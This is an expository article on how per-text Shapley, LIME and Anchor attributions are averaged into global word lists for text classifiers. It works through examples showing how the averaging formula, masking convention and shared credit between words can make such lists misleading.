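# Word lists built by averaging Shapley-value explanations over a test set, and how they can mislead

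## How scores for single predictions become a lexicon

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters which words matter to a prediction. Explanation methods address this by taking one text and one prediction and giving each word an attribution score, a number for how much that word raised or lowered the prediction. The attribution scores for one text form its local explanation. Many researchers compute local explanations for many texts, combine the scores each word received, and publish a global lexicon, a list of words with one number each. Readers usually take this lexicon for a description of what the classifier has learned.

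The scores often come from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. SHAP, a family of methods and a software library, estimates Shapley values for model predictions. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) count SHAP and the older method LIME as the two most widely adopted techniques for explaining a model after it is trained.

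### What the classifier puts out

A classifier cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes one number per class, usually a probability, and predicts the class with the highest number. Each attribution score refers to one of these numbers. In a spam filter, a word with a score of 0.2 for the class "spam" accounts for 20 percentage points of the spam probability.

Researchers often convert the probability $p$ into log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, before they explain it. On this scale, 0 means an even chance, and a move from 98% to 99% is larger than a move from 50% to 60%. The SHAP library's developers use log-odds in *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example on IMDb film reviews, arguing that probabilities do not add up in the way the method needs. In one of their reviews, the last occurrence of "good" scores 0.268 on the probability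 scale, more than four times as much as the next highest item. In log-odds it scores 1.42, and the phrase "as Babylon 5 is" comes close with 1.21. Lexicons built from probabilities and from log-odds can therefore rank the same words differently for the same model.

Simple classifiers give each word a fixed weight and add up the weights, so their table of weights is already a lexicon. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used neural networks, are context-aware models, which means a word's effect on their output depends on the words around it. They therefore have no fixed weight for each word, and averaging local explanations is one way to produce a single number per word.

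### The Shapley value of a word

Take a text with $M$ words and call the full set of words $N$. Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when it sees only the words in the subset $S$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, treat the words as players who jointly produce the output. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

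The square bracket holds the change in the output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. Each word keeps its place in the sentence, whatever the order in which the words are added.

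The scores of a text have a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=f(N)-f(\varnothing).$$

The Shapley values for a text sum to the model's output for the whole text minus its output for an empty text. Adding the words one at a time, in any order, moves the output from the second value to the first, so the changes along the way sum to that difference. Averaging over orders keeps the same total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

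"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that the Shapley value is the only way of splitting a prediction into a sum of word effects that meets three conditions. The first is local accuracy, which requires the scores and a baseline to add up to the model's output. The second is that an absent word gets a score of zero. The third is consistency, which requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others. All three conditions concern a single input, so the theorem doesn't support averaging scores over many inputs, and a lexicon built that way needs a separate justification.

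### Masking words, and the price of trying every combination

The formula requires the model's output on partial texts, but a neural classifier needs a complete one. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as an average over everything that could fill the gaps. The SHAP library uses a cruder method for text. According to the reference page for its text masker, it replaces each hidden token with the mask token from the model's vocabulary, or with an ellipsis if the vocabulary has none. It can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into one mark. It produces only one masked version each time, so it does not average over possible fillings.

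An attribution score measures what a word adds compared with whatever replaces it, and the choice of replacement can change the score by a lot. In the SHAP developers' IMDb example, the sentence "I like this movie." gets log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". Hiding "like this" behind two mask tokens lowers the output to 0.60, a probability of about 65%. Hiding the same words behind one ellipsis lowers it only to 4.22, or about 99%. The two words together therefore add 4.56 with two mask tokens but only 0.94 with an ellipsis. The "empty text" is also a convention, and its output need not be zero or even constant. In the same example, the fully masked versions of two reviews get log-odds of −0.25 and −0.16.

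Calculating Shapley values exactly is impractical for texts of ordinary length, because a text of $M$ words has $2^M$ subsets, which is over a million for twenty words and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Two shortcuts are relevant to the studies of lexicons.

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It draws a sample of subsets, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear equation that predicts the output from which words were present. Lundberg and Lee show that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers all subsets and gives a subset of size $|S|$ the weight

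$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. In a ten-word text, a subset with one visible word has seventy times the weight of a subset with five. The empty text and the full text get infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the right total.

Coefficients computed from a sample of subsets are estimates, and for text they can be poor. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews five times each, with different random seeds. With 200 sampled subsets per review, the rank correlation between two runs was 0.16, where 1 means the same order, and on average only about one of the top five tokens reappeared. With 2,000 subsets, the correlation rose to 0.37 and the time per review rose from 3.5 to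 33 seconds. With 8,000, the correlation was 0.63 and each review took two minutes. The estimates were less consistent for longer texts. Random errors affect a lexicon less than a single explanation because errors in different texts partly cancel when averaged, but this helps little for a word that occurs only three times.

Partition SHAP arranges the tokens of a text in a tree, divides the credit between the large branches, and then divides each branch's share among its smaller branches. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but respect groups. According to SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. With an exact run of Kernel SHAP, it grows exponentially. Words in the same branch also share credit as a group, which SHAP's developers present as an advantage when features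 are strongly correlated. For a lexicon, this also has a drawback, because a word's score now depends partly on which neighbours the tree put it with.

### LIME, Integrated Gradients and Anchor

Several of the most informative studies of word lists used other explanation methods, such as LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random words from one text, records the model's output for each shortened version, and fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. A word's attribution score is its coefficient in the linear model.

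*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes Integrated Gradients, which works on the numerical vectors that represent words inside a neural network. The method moves these vectors in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to their actual values, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents Anchor, a method that looks for an anchor, meaning a word or group of words for which the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time when the rest of the text is randomly changed. A list built on Anchor typically counts how often each word was an anchor.

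All these methods attach something countable to a word in a text, so researchers can average any of them in the same way, but the numbers have different properties. Integrated Gradients scores, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. LIME scores need not, because LIME's regression uses weights chosen by rule of thumb. Anchor counts are never negative. Even two methods whose scores have the same total can divide it differently. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 against a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, gives each a half. A finding about averaged LIME scores therefore carries over to averaged Shapley values if it results from the averaging, but may not if it results from how LIME assigns scores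 in a single text.

### From local explanations to a word list

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) gives a general definition. For a finite collection of texts and a classifier, a global aggregation is any function that assigns a number to each pair of a word from the collection and a class. This definition leaves many choices open, and a researcher has to make them in a series of steps.

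A lexicon is built from the local explanations of a set of texts, called the explanation set. These may be training texts or held-out texts, which the model did not see in training. Computing time limits the size of the set. At 33 seconds per text, Kernel SHAP would need almost four days for 10,000 reviews, and Mor and colleagues report nearly two days for 10,000 documents with the released version of Anchor. Researchers therefore often explain only a sample or shorten the texts. The IMDb example in the SHAP documentation uses the first 500 characters of twenty test reviews.

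The researcher must also choose which output class to explain. With two classes and scores in log-odds, the choice hardly matters, because each word's score for one class is its score for the other with the sign reversed. With more than two classes, each class has its own lexicon. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) classifies the utterances of people working on a problem together, using ten social-cognitive and three affective classes.

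Next, the explanation method scores every text, producing a table with one row for each token in each text. A token is often only a fragment of a word. In one IMDb review, "sci-fi" appears as "sci", with a score of 0.45, and "-fi", with 0.43. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) describes the usual fix. RoBERTa's tokenizer marks the tokens that begin a new word, so a program can group the pieces of each word and add their scores, which gives "sci-fi" 0.88. The scores are added because this keeps the text's total unchanged, whereas averaging would break local accuracy and understate the scores of long or unusual words, which tokenizers tend to split. Grouping can also go wrong, and the same study used extra rules to handle run-together strings such as "nationalismfueled".

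Partition SHAP creates the opposite problem, because it can give a single score to a group of words. When the method stops before it reaches single tokens, the library divides the group's score equally among its tokens, according to *text plot*, another page of the SHAP documentation. In one review there, the words "I found" jointly score −2.11, so "I" enters the lexicon with −1.05. In another, a passage of 82 tokens scores 1.31, and each token receives 0.016 regardless of what it contributed. Readers of the finished list cannot tell these shares from scores computed for individual words.

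Next, the program groups all rows with the same word. Whoever builds the lexicon has to decide whether "Good" and "good" count as the same word, and likewise "film" and "films". Grouping discards the sentence around each word, but some of the context can be kept. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) grouped explanations by dialogue act, the function of an utterance in a conversation, such as a question or a request. It compared the resulting lists with one list for the whole dataset, using a deletion test that removes the highest-ranked words and measures how far the prediction moves. The lists by dialogue act moved the prediction further for every dataset, class and combining formula in the study. Even coarse information about context can evidently recover some of what a single list loses.

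Suppose a word $w$ occurs $n$ times in the explanation set, with scores $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$. The common ways to combine them are the sum, the signed mean and the mean absolute score:

$$\text{sum}(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_k,\qquad \text{signed mean}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_k,\qquad \text{mean absolute score}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|\phi_k|.$$

The signed mean shows whether a word raises or lowers the model's output on average, while the mean absolute score shows only how strongly the word affects it. The two can differ widely. In the first two IMDb reviews, the word "but" occurs three times, with log-odds scores of 0.76, −1.74 and 0.10. Its signed mean is −0.29, which suggests a mildly negative word. Its mean absolute score is 0.87, about three times as large, because the word mattered in two of the three places but in opposite directions, so those scores partly cancel in the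 signed mean.

The absolute value of a mean is not the same as a mean of absolute values. The study of collaborative problem solving averages a word's Shapley values for a class with their signs, then picks the top twenty words by the absolute value of that average. For "but" this gives 0.29, because positive and negative values cancel before the absolute value is taken. Estimation errors also tend to cancel in a signed mean, but they cannot cancel in a mean absolute score, so a word with no effect on the model still scores above zero.

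Other formulas are in use. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues scored each word over a whole collection of texts by taking the square root of its summed absolute LIME weights. They used the scores to choose a varied set of example texts to show to people. Taking the square root doesn't change how the words rank. The developers of SHAP demonstrate both a sum and a maximum of absolute scores and warn that the choice can make a big difference, partly because a sum favours common words. Mor and colleagues add that a mean can favour rare ones.

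In the last step, a researcher may drop words that occur fewer than a minimum number of times, or function words such as "the" and "and", which carry little content. The program then ranks the remaining words and prints the top ten or twenty. A word may therefore be missing from the list because of a filter rather than because of how the model uses it. Words that do make the list can also be printed incorrectly. Zia and Malik found that the standard SHAP and LIME plots displayed Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew words so badly that text-recognition software misread 82% to 98% of the characters, although the scores beside them were correct.

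### A model with two words

A hypothetical sentiment model with a two-word vocabulary shows what the averaging does. It outputs 0 for an empty text, 1 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and −1 for "not good". The text "good" has only one word, so that word's score is the whole output, 1.

"Not good" allows two orders. If "good" enters first, it moves the output from 0 to 1. If it enters after "not", it moves the output from −0.2 to −1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes:

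$$\phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(-1-(-0.2))\bigr]=\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.1.$$

The same calculation for "not" gives

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(-0.2-0)+(-1-1)\bigr]=\tfrac12(-0.2-2)=-1.1.$$

The two scores sum to the model's output of −1, as local accuracy requires. Taken separately, "good" contributes 1 and "not" contributes −0.2, for a total of 0.8. Combining them therefore adds a further −1.8 that belongs to neither word alone. The Shapley value splits this amount evenly, so "good" gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and "not" gets −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1. The small positive score for "good" is the average of its effect alone (1) and its effect after "not" (−0.8).

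A lexicon can score each word by its signed mean, the average of its Shapley values over the texts that contain it. Suppose that in one explanation set, nine texts in ten are "good" and one is "not good". The signed mean of "good" is then $(9\times 1+0.1)/10=0.91$. In a second set, where the two texts are equally common, it is $(1+0.1)/2=0.55$, even though the model is the same and only the mix of texts has changed. "Not" scores −1.1 in both sets because it occurs only in "not good".

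A reader might try to predict the model's output for a text by adding the scores of its words. The table compares that sum with the model's actual output.

| Text | Model's output | Lexicon sum, nine texts in ten "good" | Lexicon sum, both texts equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| "not" | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| "not good" | −1 | −0.19 | −0.55 |

In the first set, the lexicon's score for "good", the text that makes up most of the set, is close to the model's output. For "not good" the lexicon gives 0.91 − 1.1 = −0.19, while the model gives −1. For "not" alone, which appears in neither set, the lexicon gives −1.1, far below the model's −0.2. Better averaging would not fix this, because no pair of scores fits all three texts. To match the model on the single words, "good" would have to score 1 and "not" −0.2, but then "not good" would score 0.8, which has the wrong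 sign.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. The local explanations here match it exactly, but they combine into a lexicon that misstates the model's output for every text in the table. Local accuracy still holds for the collection as a whole. Over the ten texts of the first set, the scores sum to 9.1 for "good" and −1.1 for "not", which makes 8, and the model's ten outputs also sum to 8.

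If a classifier is additive, giving each word a fixed weight, then a word's score against an empty text equals that weight in every text where the word appears once. The signed mean therefore equals the weight exactly, whatever the mix of texts, and sums of lexicon scores reproduce the model's output. The errors in the example all come from the −1.8 that the two words produce together. How badly a real lexicon misleads depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from such joint effects, and on how evenly the explanation set samples the contexts in which they occur.

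### What a lexicon may describe

People draw three sorts of conclusion from a list of averaged scores, and the lists support them very unequally.

The most modest claim describes the model only on the texts in the explanation set. For the invented model above, "Across these ten texts, 'good' scored 0.91 on average" is correct. A statement of this kind holds for any model, as long as the scores are accurate estimates and the reader knows the output scale, the masking convention and the combining formula. It remains correct when the word's effect varies with context, because an average doesn't specify the score in any single text.

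Saying that "good" raises this model's output in any text is a broader claim about the model in general. This is a prediction about new texts, so it can be false even when the first statement is true. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they noted that an explanation that is accurate near one text need not hold globally. Two years later they illustrated this with LIME explanations of a neural sentiment model's predictions for two short texts. In one, "not" had a positive score because it appeared in "not bad". A reader who applied that score to "not good" would have expected the wrong effect. Averaging the two scores for "not" would give a number near the middle that fits neither sentence.

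In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. From the training data, they computed how strongly each token leans towards safe or unsafe use, which is a kind of global word score based on counts. "Kill" leans towards unsafe, which is right for "How to kill someone?" but wrong for "How to kill a computer process?" They therefore designed the training procedure to ignore the global score whenever it conflicts with the word's label in its sentence. Readers of a finished lexicon have no such safeguard, but they can check the spread of scores behind each average. The SHAP documentation shows how to extract every score for a single token across all the explained texts. If the scores for "kill" or "but" fall on both sides of zero, the average is a poor guide to new texts.

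The most ambitious way to read the lexicon is as a description of language in the world, where "good" is how people express approval or "Christmas" is a sign of spam. The second example is real. When Mor and colleagues aggregated Anchor explanations of a BERT model, "Christmas" was among the words that pushed it most strongly toward labeling Amazon reviews of toys and games as spam. This may be useful to know about the model and that dataset, but it would be strange to claim that the word signals spam in English generally. Such a claim requires evidence that the associations the model learned match real usage and that the dataset is a fair sample of that usage.

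High accuracy on held-out data does not show that a classifier relies on words related to its topic. In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. A LIME explanation of a single message, with no averaging, gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation correctly described the classifier, but the held-out messages had the same headers, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem. On a new collection of 819 web pages for each class, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages and rose to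 69.0% on the web pages.

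## Sentiment and newsgroup texts: the averaging formula changes the ranking

The 2016 experiment with newsgroup messages used LIME to explain one message at a time. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) used LIME to explain every text in two test sets, then compared three formulas for combining the scores into a lexicon. The researchers computed no Shapley values, but most of the problems they found arise in the combining step, which works the same way for Shapley values.

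The experiments used two neural networks that are small by current standards. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, learned to label sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp (1,000 from each) as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. A CNN, a network that detects short patterns of neighbouring words, learned to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, such as hockey, medicine and space, with an accuracy of about 0.75.

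### Three formulas and their assumptions

Write $W_{ij}$ for the LIME score of word $j$ in text $i$. The summed score, which comes from the original LIME paper, is

$$I^{\text{sum}}_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

Van der Linden and colleagues point out that this formula is based on the assumptions that a word has more effect on the model's predictions if it has higher scores and if it occurs more often. The second assumption is doubtful for words such as "the" and "is".

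The average score removes the assumption about frequency by dividing by $n_j$, the number of texts in which the word has a score other than zero:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i |W_{ij}|.$$

Averaging assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, which can easily be false with 20 topics. Suppose "goal" scores 0.8 in ten hockey posts and 0.02 in ninety posts on other topics. Its average is 0.098, so it ranks below a word that scores 0.1 everywhere and identifies no topic.

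The entropy-weighted score starts from the summed score and reduces it for words whose scores are spread over many classes. For each class $c$, it takes the summed score over only those texts that the model assigned to $c$. Dividing by the total over all classes gives the word's share $p_{cj}$ in each class. The entropy of these shares,

$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},$$

is zero if one class has everything and reaches its maximum if all classes have equal shares. The final score is

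$$I^{H}_j=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I^{\text{sum}}_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The assumption here is that an important word is one that matters to few classes.

All three formulas also assume that a score of 0.3 means the same thing in every text. Van der Linden and colleagues kept this assumption but doubted it, because the size of a LIME score depends on how many words the explanation covers and on the predicted probability that the linear model approximates.

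### How "the" outranks "awful"

Two invented words show how much the choice between a sum and an average matters.

| Word | Texts | Score in each text | Sum | Root of the sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.01 |
| "awful" | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.53 | 0.8 |

The sum ranks "the" first, although "awful" has eighty times the effect in any text where it appears. Averaging ranks "awful" first. Explaining more texts doesn't correct the ranking by sum, because doubling the number of texts doubles both totals. The 0.01 for "the" may not be a real effect, because estimation errors cannot cancel once the formula drops the signs, and a sum adds them up with every occurrence.

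The ranking also depends on the denominator. If a program divides each word's sum by the total number of texts, instead of the number that contain the word, every sum is divided by the same number and "the" ranks first again.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because the average for a word that occurs once is a single estimate, and its error isn't reduced. Suppose 10,000 words with no effect on the model's output occur once each, and estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 27 of those words will score above 0.6 in absolute value by chance. They would fill a top-twenty list and push out a word that reliably scores 0.6 in hundreds of texts.

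### The deletion test

To find out which formula describes the model best, van der Linden and colleagues adapted a test that other researchers had used for single explanations. For each text, the program ranks the words by their scores in the global lexicon. It removes the top word and records how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls, then removes the next word as well, and so on. If $x_i^k$ is text $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words and $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, the result after $K$ removals is

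$$\text{AOPC}(K)=\frac{1}{K+1}\,\operatorname*{avg}_i\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x_i^0)-f(x_i^k)\bigr].$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 without "awful", to 0.80 without "slow" and to 0.50 without both. A lexicon that ranks "awful" first produces drops of 0, 0.30 and 0.40, which average to an AOPC of 0.23. One that ranks "slow" first produces drops of 0, 0.10 and 0.40, which average to 0.17. The same two words are removed in both cases, but the first ranking scores higher because the probability falls sooner.

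The researchers removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each newsgroup post, and compared the results with random removal, averaged over five runs. The summed score did only slightly better than random removal on both tasks. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest affected predictions no more than average words did. A likely reason is that common words make up most of any text, so both methods delete many of the same words.

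The average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better, and their curves started much more steeply. The average was slightly ahead on the sentiment texts, while the entropy-weighted score was ahead by a wider margin on the newsgroup posts. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. Every explanation covers both classes when there are two, but only the predicted class when there are 20, and posts on unrelated topics then pull down the high average of a word such as "goal".

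The entropy formula may be a further reason. Suppose the model classifies seven of the eight texts with "awful" as negative and one as positive, and the word has a score of magnitude 0.8 in each. The class sums are 5.6 and 0.8, and their square roots are 2.37 and 0.89, which gives shares of 73% and 27%. With two classes, this entropy is 85% of the maximum, so "awful" keeps only 15% of its summed score. With 20 classes, the same split gives 20% of the maximum, and the word keeps 80%. The large reduction in the two-class case is also unjustified, because "awful" presumably has the same effect in all eight texts, counting towards the negative verdict in seven and against the positive verdict in the other.

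The researchers also plotted the top ten words per class for eight of the newsgroups. The summed score mixed topical words with common words and punctuation marks, some of which appeared for several topics. The average removed the common words and punctuation, but its top words formed recognisable topic groups for only a minority of the classes. The entropy-weighted score produced recognisable groups for most classes. This agrees with the deletion test, although a list can look sensible without reflecting the words the model relies on.

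### Shared credit between words that do the same job

The assumption that scores are comparable across texts is a particular problem for Shapley values, as a simple model shows. The model outputs 1 if a review contains at least one word of praise and 0 otherwise. If we add the words of a review with $k$ words of praise in random order, the output changes only once, from 0 to 1, when we add the first word of praise. Each of the $k$ words is equally likely to be that word, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$.

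Local accuracy and symmetry together give the same answer. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) defines symmetry as equal scores for players that contribute equally to every group. The $k$ interchangeable words must therefore split a total of 1 equally, so each gets $1/k$.

Now suppose "decent" is the only word of praise in each of ten short reviews, while "superb" appears in ten gushing reviews that each contain four other words of praise. "Decent" averages 1 and "superb" averages 0.2. A reader of the lexicon would conclude that the model treats "decent" as five times as strong, when it treats the two words identically. "Superb" scores lower only because it shares the credit with four other words in each review. Dividing each score by the total for its text would not fix this, because the total is already 1 in every review.

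Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove a related result for duplicated inputs. They add an input C, an exact copy of B, to a model with inputs A and B, and fill in missing inputs with values that fit the visible ones. The predictions stay the same, but the scores of both A and B change, and the combined score of B and C differs from B's original score. Redundancy can therefore also change the scores of inputs that aren't redundant.

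Equal shares also hide how the words work together. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) illustrates this with the words "costs" and "$200". Each word gets a score of 1 whether an output of 2 requires both words or either word alone is enough. Yet removing one word reduces the output to 0 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same ambiguity for "nice" and "good" in a sentiment model.

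Real networks rarely follow such a strict rule, but they can behave similarly. In sentences from a sentiment dataset, *Explaining Explanations* (2020) found that a network's output levels off once it is negative enough, so each of several negative words gets a smaller score than it would alone. Using log-odds removes the part of this effect that comes from converting the output to a probability, but not the part that comes from redundancy inside the network, as in the model that needs only one word of praise.

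### A model of the errors in Anchor

Mor and colleagues looked for a formula that is not biased towards common words, as sums are, or towards rare words, as averages are. They worked with Anchor, which either marks an occurrence of a word as an anchor or does not. For a given class, each word therefore has a number of occurrences that Anchor marked and a number that it did not.

Some of these marks are mistakes. To allow for them, the researchers imagine that a random process fills each position in a text with a word. At an unmarked position, the word comes from a distribution $p$ of ordinary words. At a marked position, it comes with probability $\alpha$ from a distribution $q$ of genuine anchor words. Otherwise the mark is an error and the word comes from $p$. The researchers then estimate which $p$ and $q$ make the actual texts most probable. If $a^+_w$ is the word's share of all marked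 positions and $a^-_w$ is its share of all unmarked positions, the estimate is

$$\tilde q_w=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,a^+_w-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)a^-_w.$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5, which amounts to assuming that half of all marks are errors. The formula then becomes $2a^+_w-a^-_w$, or twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of everything else. The table applies it to invented counts for a collection with 2,000 marked and 100,000 unmarked positions.

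| Word | Marked | Unmarked | Square root of marks | Average | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 40 | 5,000 | 6.3 | 0.008 | −0.010 |
| "broke" | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| "tipping" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Each formula ranks a different word first. The square root ranks "the" first because it occurs so often that it collected 40 marks. The average ranks "tipping" first because its only occurrence was marked. The noise model ranks "broke" first because it lowers the score of "the" for its large share of unmarked positions and gives little weight to a single mark. A later smoothing step turns negative values into valid probabilities without changing the order.

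Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on tweets about the coronavirus, tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and Amazon reviews of toys and of home goods, with the reviews labelled as spam or not. They used only texts of up to 200 characters. Their main model was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and BERT and logistic regression gave consistent results. For toy reviews that were not spam, the top words under the average included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Under the square root, "not", "but", "it" and "the" were at the top. Under the noise model, "not" and "but" stayed at the top, "disappointment" and "broke" rose, and "it" was still sixth. For the positive coronavirus tweets, "corona" fell from 15th under the square root to about 750th under the noise model.

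In Mor and colleagues' deletion test, the plain average did worst, while the noise model, the square root and the entropy-weighted score performed similarly. This seems to reverse the 2019 result, in which the average did well and the sum barely beat chance. Part of the difference may come from using Anchor instead of LIME, since a word that occurs once and is an anchor there gets the highest possible average. But the tests also differed. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text, following the whole ranking. Mor and colleagues removed only words on the top-twenty list, so texts without those words stayed unchanged. If each of the twenty words occurs in just one of 5,000 texts, at most twenty texts change, and the average drop cannot exceed 0.4 percentage points, however much those words affect the model's output.

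The 2019 test therefore measures how well the lexicon orders the words within a text, while the 2023 test measures how much of the model's behaviour over a collection depends on a short list, which gives lists of common words an advantage. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* provides further evidence of this. It applied the 2023 test to Faith-SHAP scores, which are related to Shapley values, and treated a token as an anchor for a class if its score favoured that class. The drops were smaller for messages that the model attributed to people than for those it attributed to AI. The study's explanation is that human vocabulary varies more, so fewer of the twenty listed tokens occur in any one message.

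Mor and colleagues also added words instead of removing them. They wrote short sentences containing words from their lists, appended each sentence to every text of the opposite class, and repeated the test with a near-synonym in place of the listed word. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered accuracy by 60 points, compared with 8 points when "usual" replaced "small". Adding "People should support others more" to coronavirus tweets lowered accuracy by 62 points, compared with 1 point when "back" replaced "support". These results show that the listed words strongly affect the model's predictions. But each word was tested in only one manually written sentence, so the results do not establish that it has the same effect in other contexts.

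### What it costs to explain a whole collection

A lexicon built on Anchor requires a separate test of every word in every text. Better programming alone cut the run on 10,000 documents from two days to a little over an hour. Mor and colleagues then used the fact that a user wants only the top twenty words, not an exact score for every word.

Their program keeps a provisional top-twenty list and updates it after each text, so a user can stop early. It skips any word that could not reach the list even if every remaining occurrence were an anchor, which cuts running time by 30% to 40%. It also saves time by making the explanations less careful. It picks replacement words from 50 suggestions instead of 500, accepts anchors with less certainty, and lowers the threshold for words that were often anchors in earlier texts. It ignores function words and words with fewer than five occurrences.

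Together these measures made the calculation up to 30 times faster, and about 80% of the words on the quick lists also appeared on the full ones. Using all the measures generally lowered the deletion score, though using 50 suggestions alone consistently improved it. Accepting anchors with less certainty saved time and usually improved the lists, apparently because errors in single explanations matter less after aggregation.

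Only part of this applies to Shapley values. Kernel SHAP scores all the words of a text together, so skipping one word saves little computation. Explaining many texts roughly instead of a few precisely should still work for a signed mean, but it would raise the mean absolute scores of words that don't affect the model's output.

### Four summaries of the same SHAP scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared summaries of actual SHAP scores. Their data were tables about people instead of texts, and they combined scores over the training data. One model predicted from US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and another predicted the risk of death from health records. For each model they ranked the features by the mean absolute score, which the SHAP library uses by default, and by three alternatives:

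- the range, from a feature's lowest score to its highest
- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile
- the share of people for whom the feature was among the three with the largest scores

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but was among the top three for 34%. Capital gain's high mean made it look generally important, but the model relied on it heavily for only a minority of people. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range, but only the white count had a wide typical range, so the red count's importance may come from a few outliers.

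These rankings disagree only because the features' scores have differently shaped distributions. Frequency doesn't affect them, since every person in the census table has a value for every feature. All features therefore have equally many scores, and a sum and a mean rank them identically. Texts add a second problem, because some words occur more often than others. Voting for the top three words in each text, for instance, would put "awful" far down the list if it occurred in only eight texts, even if it came first in all of them.

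Okeson and colleagues also interviewed developers who regularly use explanation tools. All ten in a preliminary study relied on the default ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew its weaknesses. Seven of them later examined one of the models with the default ranking alone and then with all four rankings. They became less certain about what the model had learned, and one said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals". One participant first listed capital gain among the important features, then traced its position to outliers. Another found a group of patients with implausibly low blood pressure, which suggested data errors. Several worried about the time such comparisons take. The sample was too small to show how common these reactions are, but the greater caution was justified because the default ranking had hidden real differences between features.

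### What deletion tests miss

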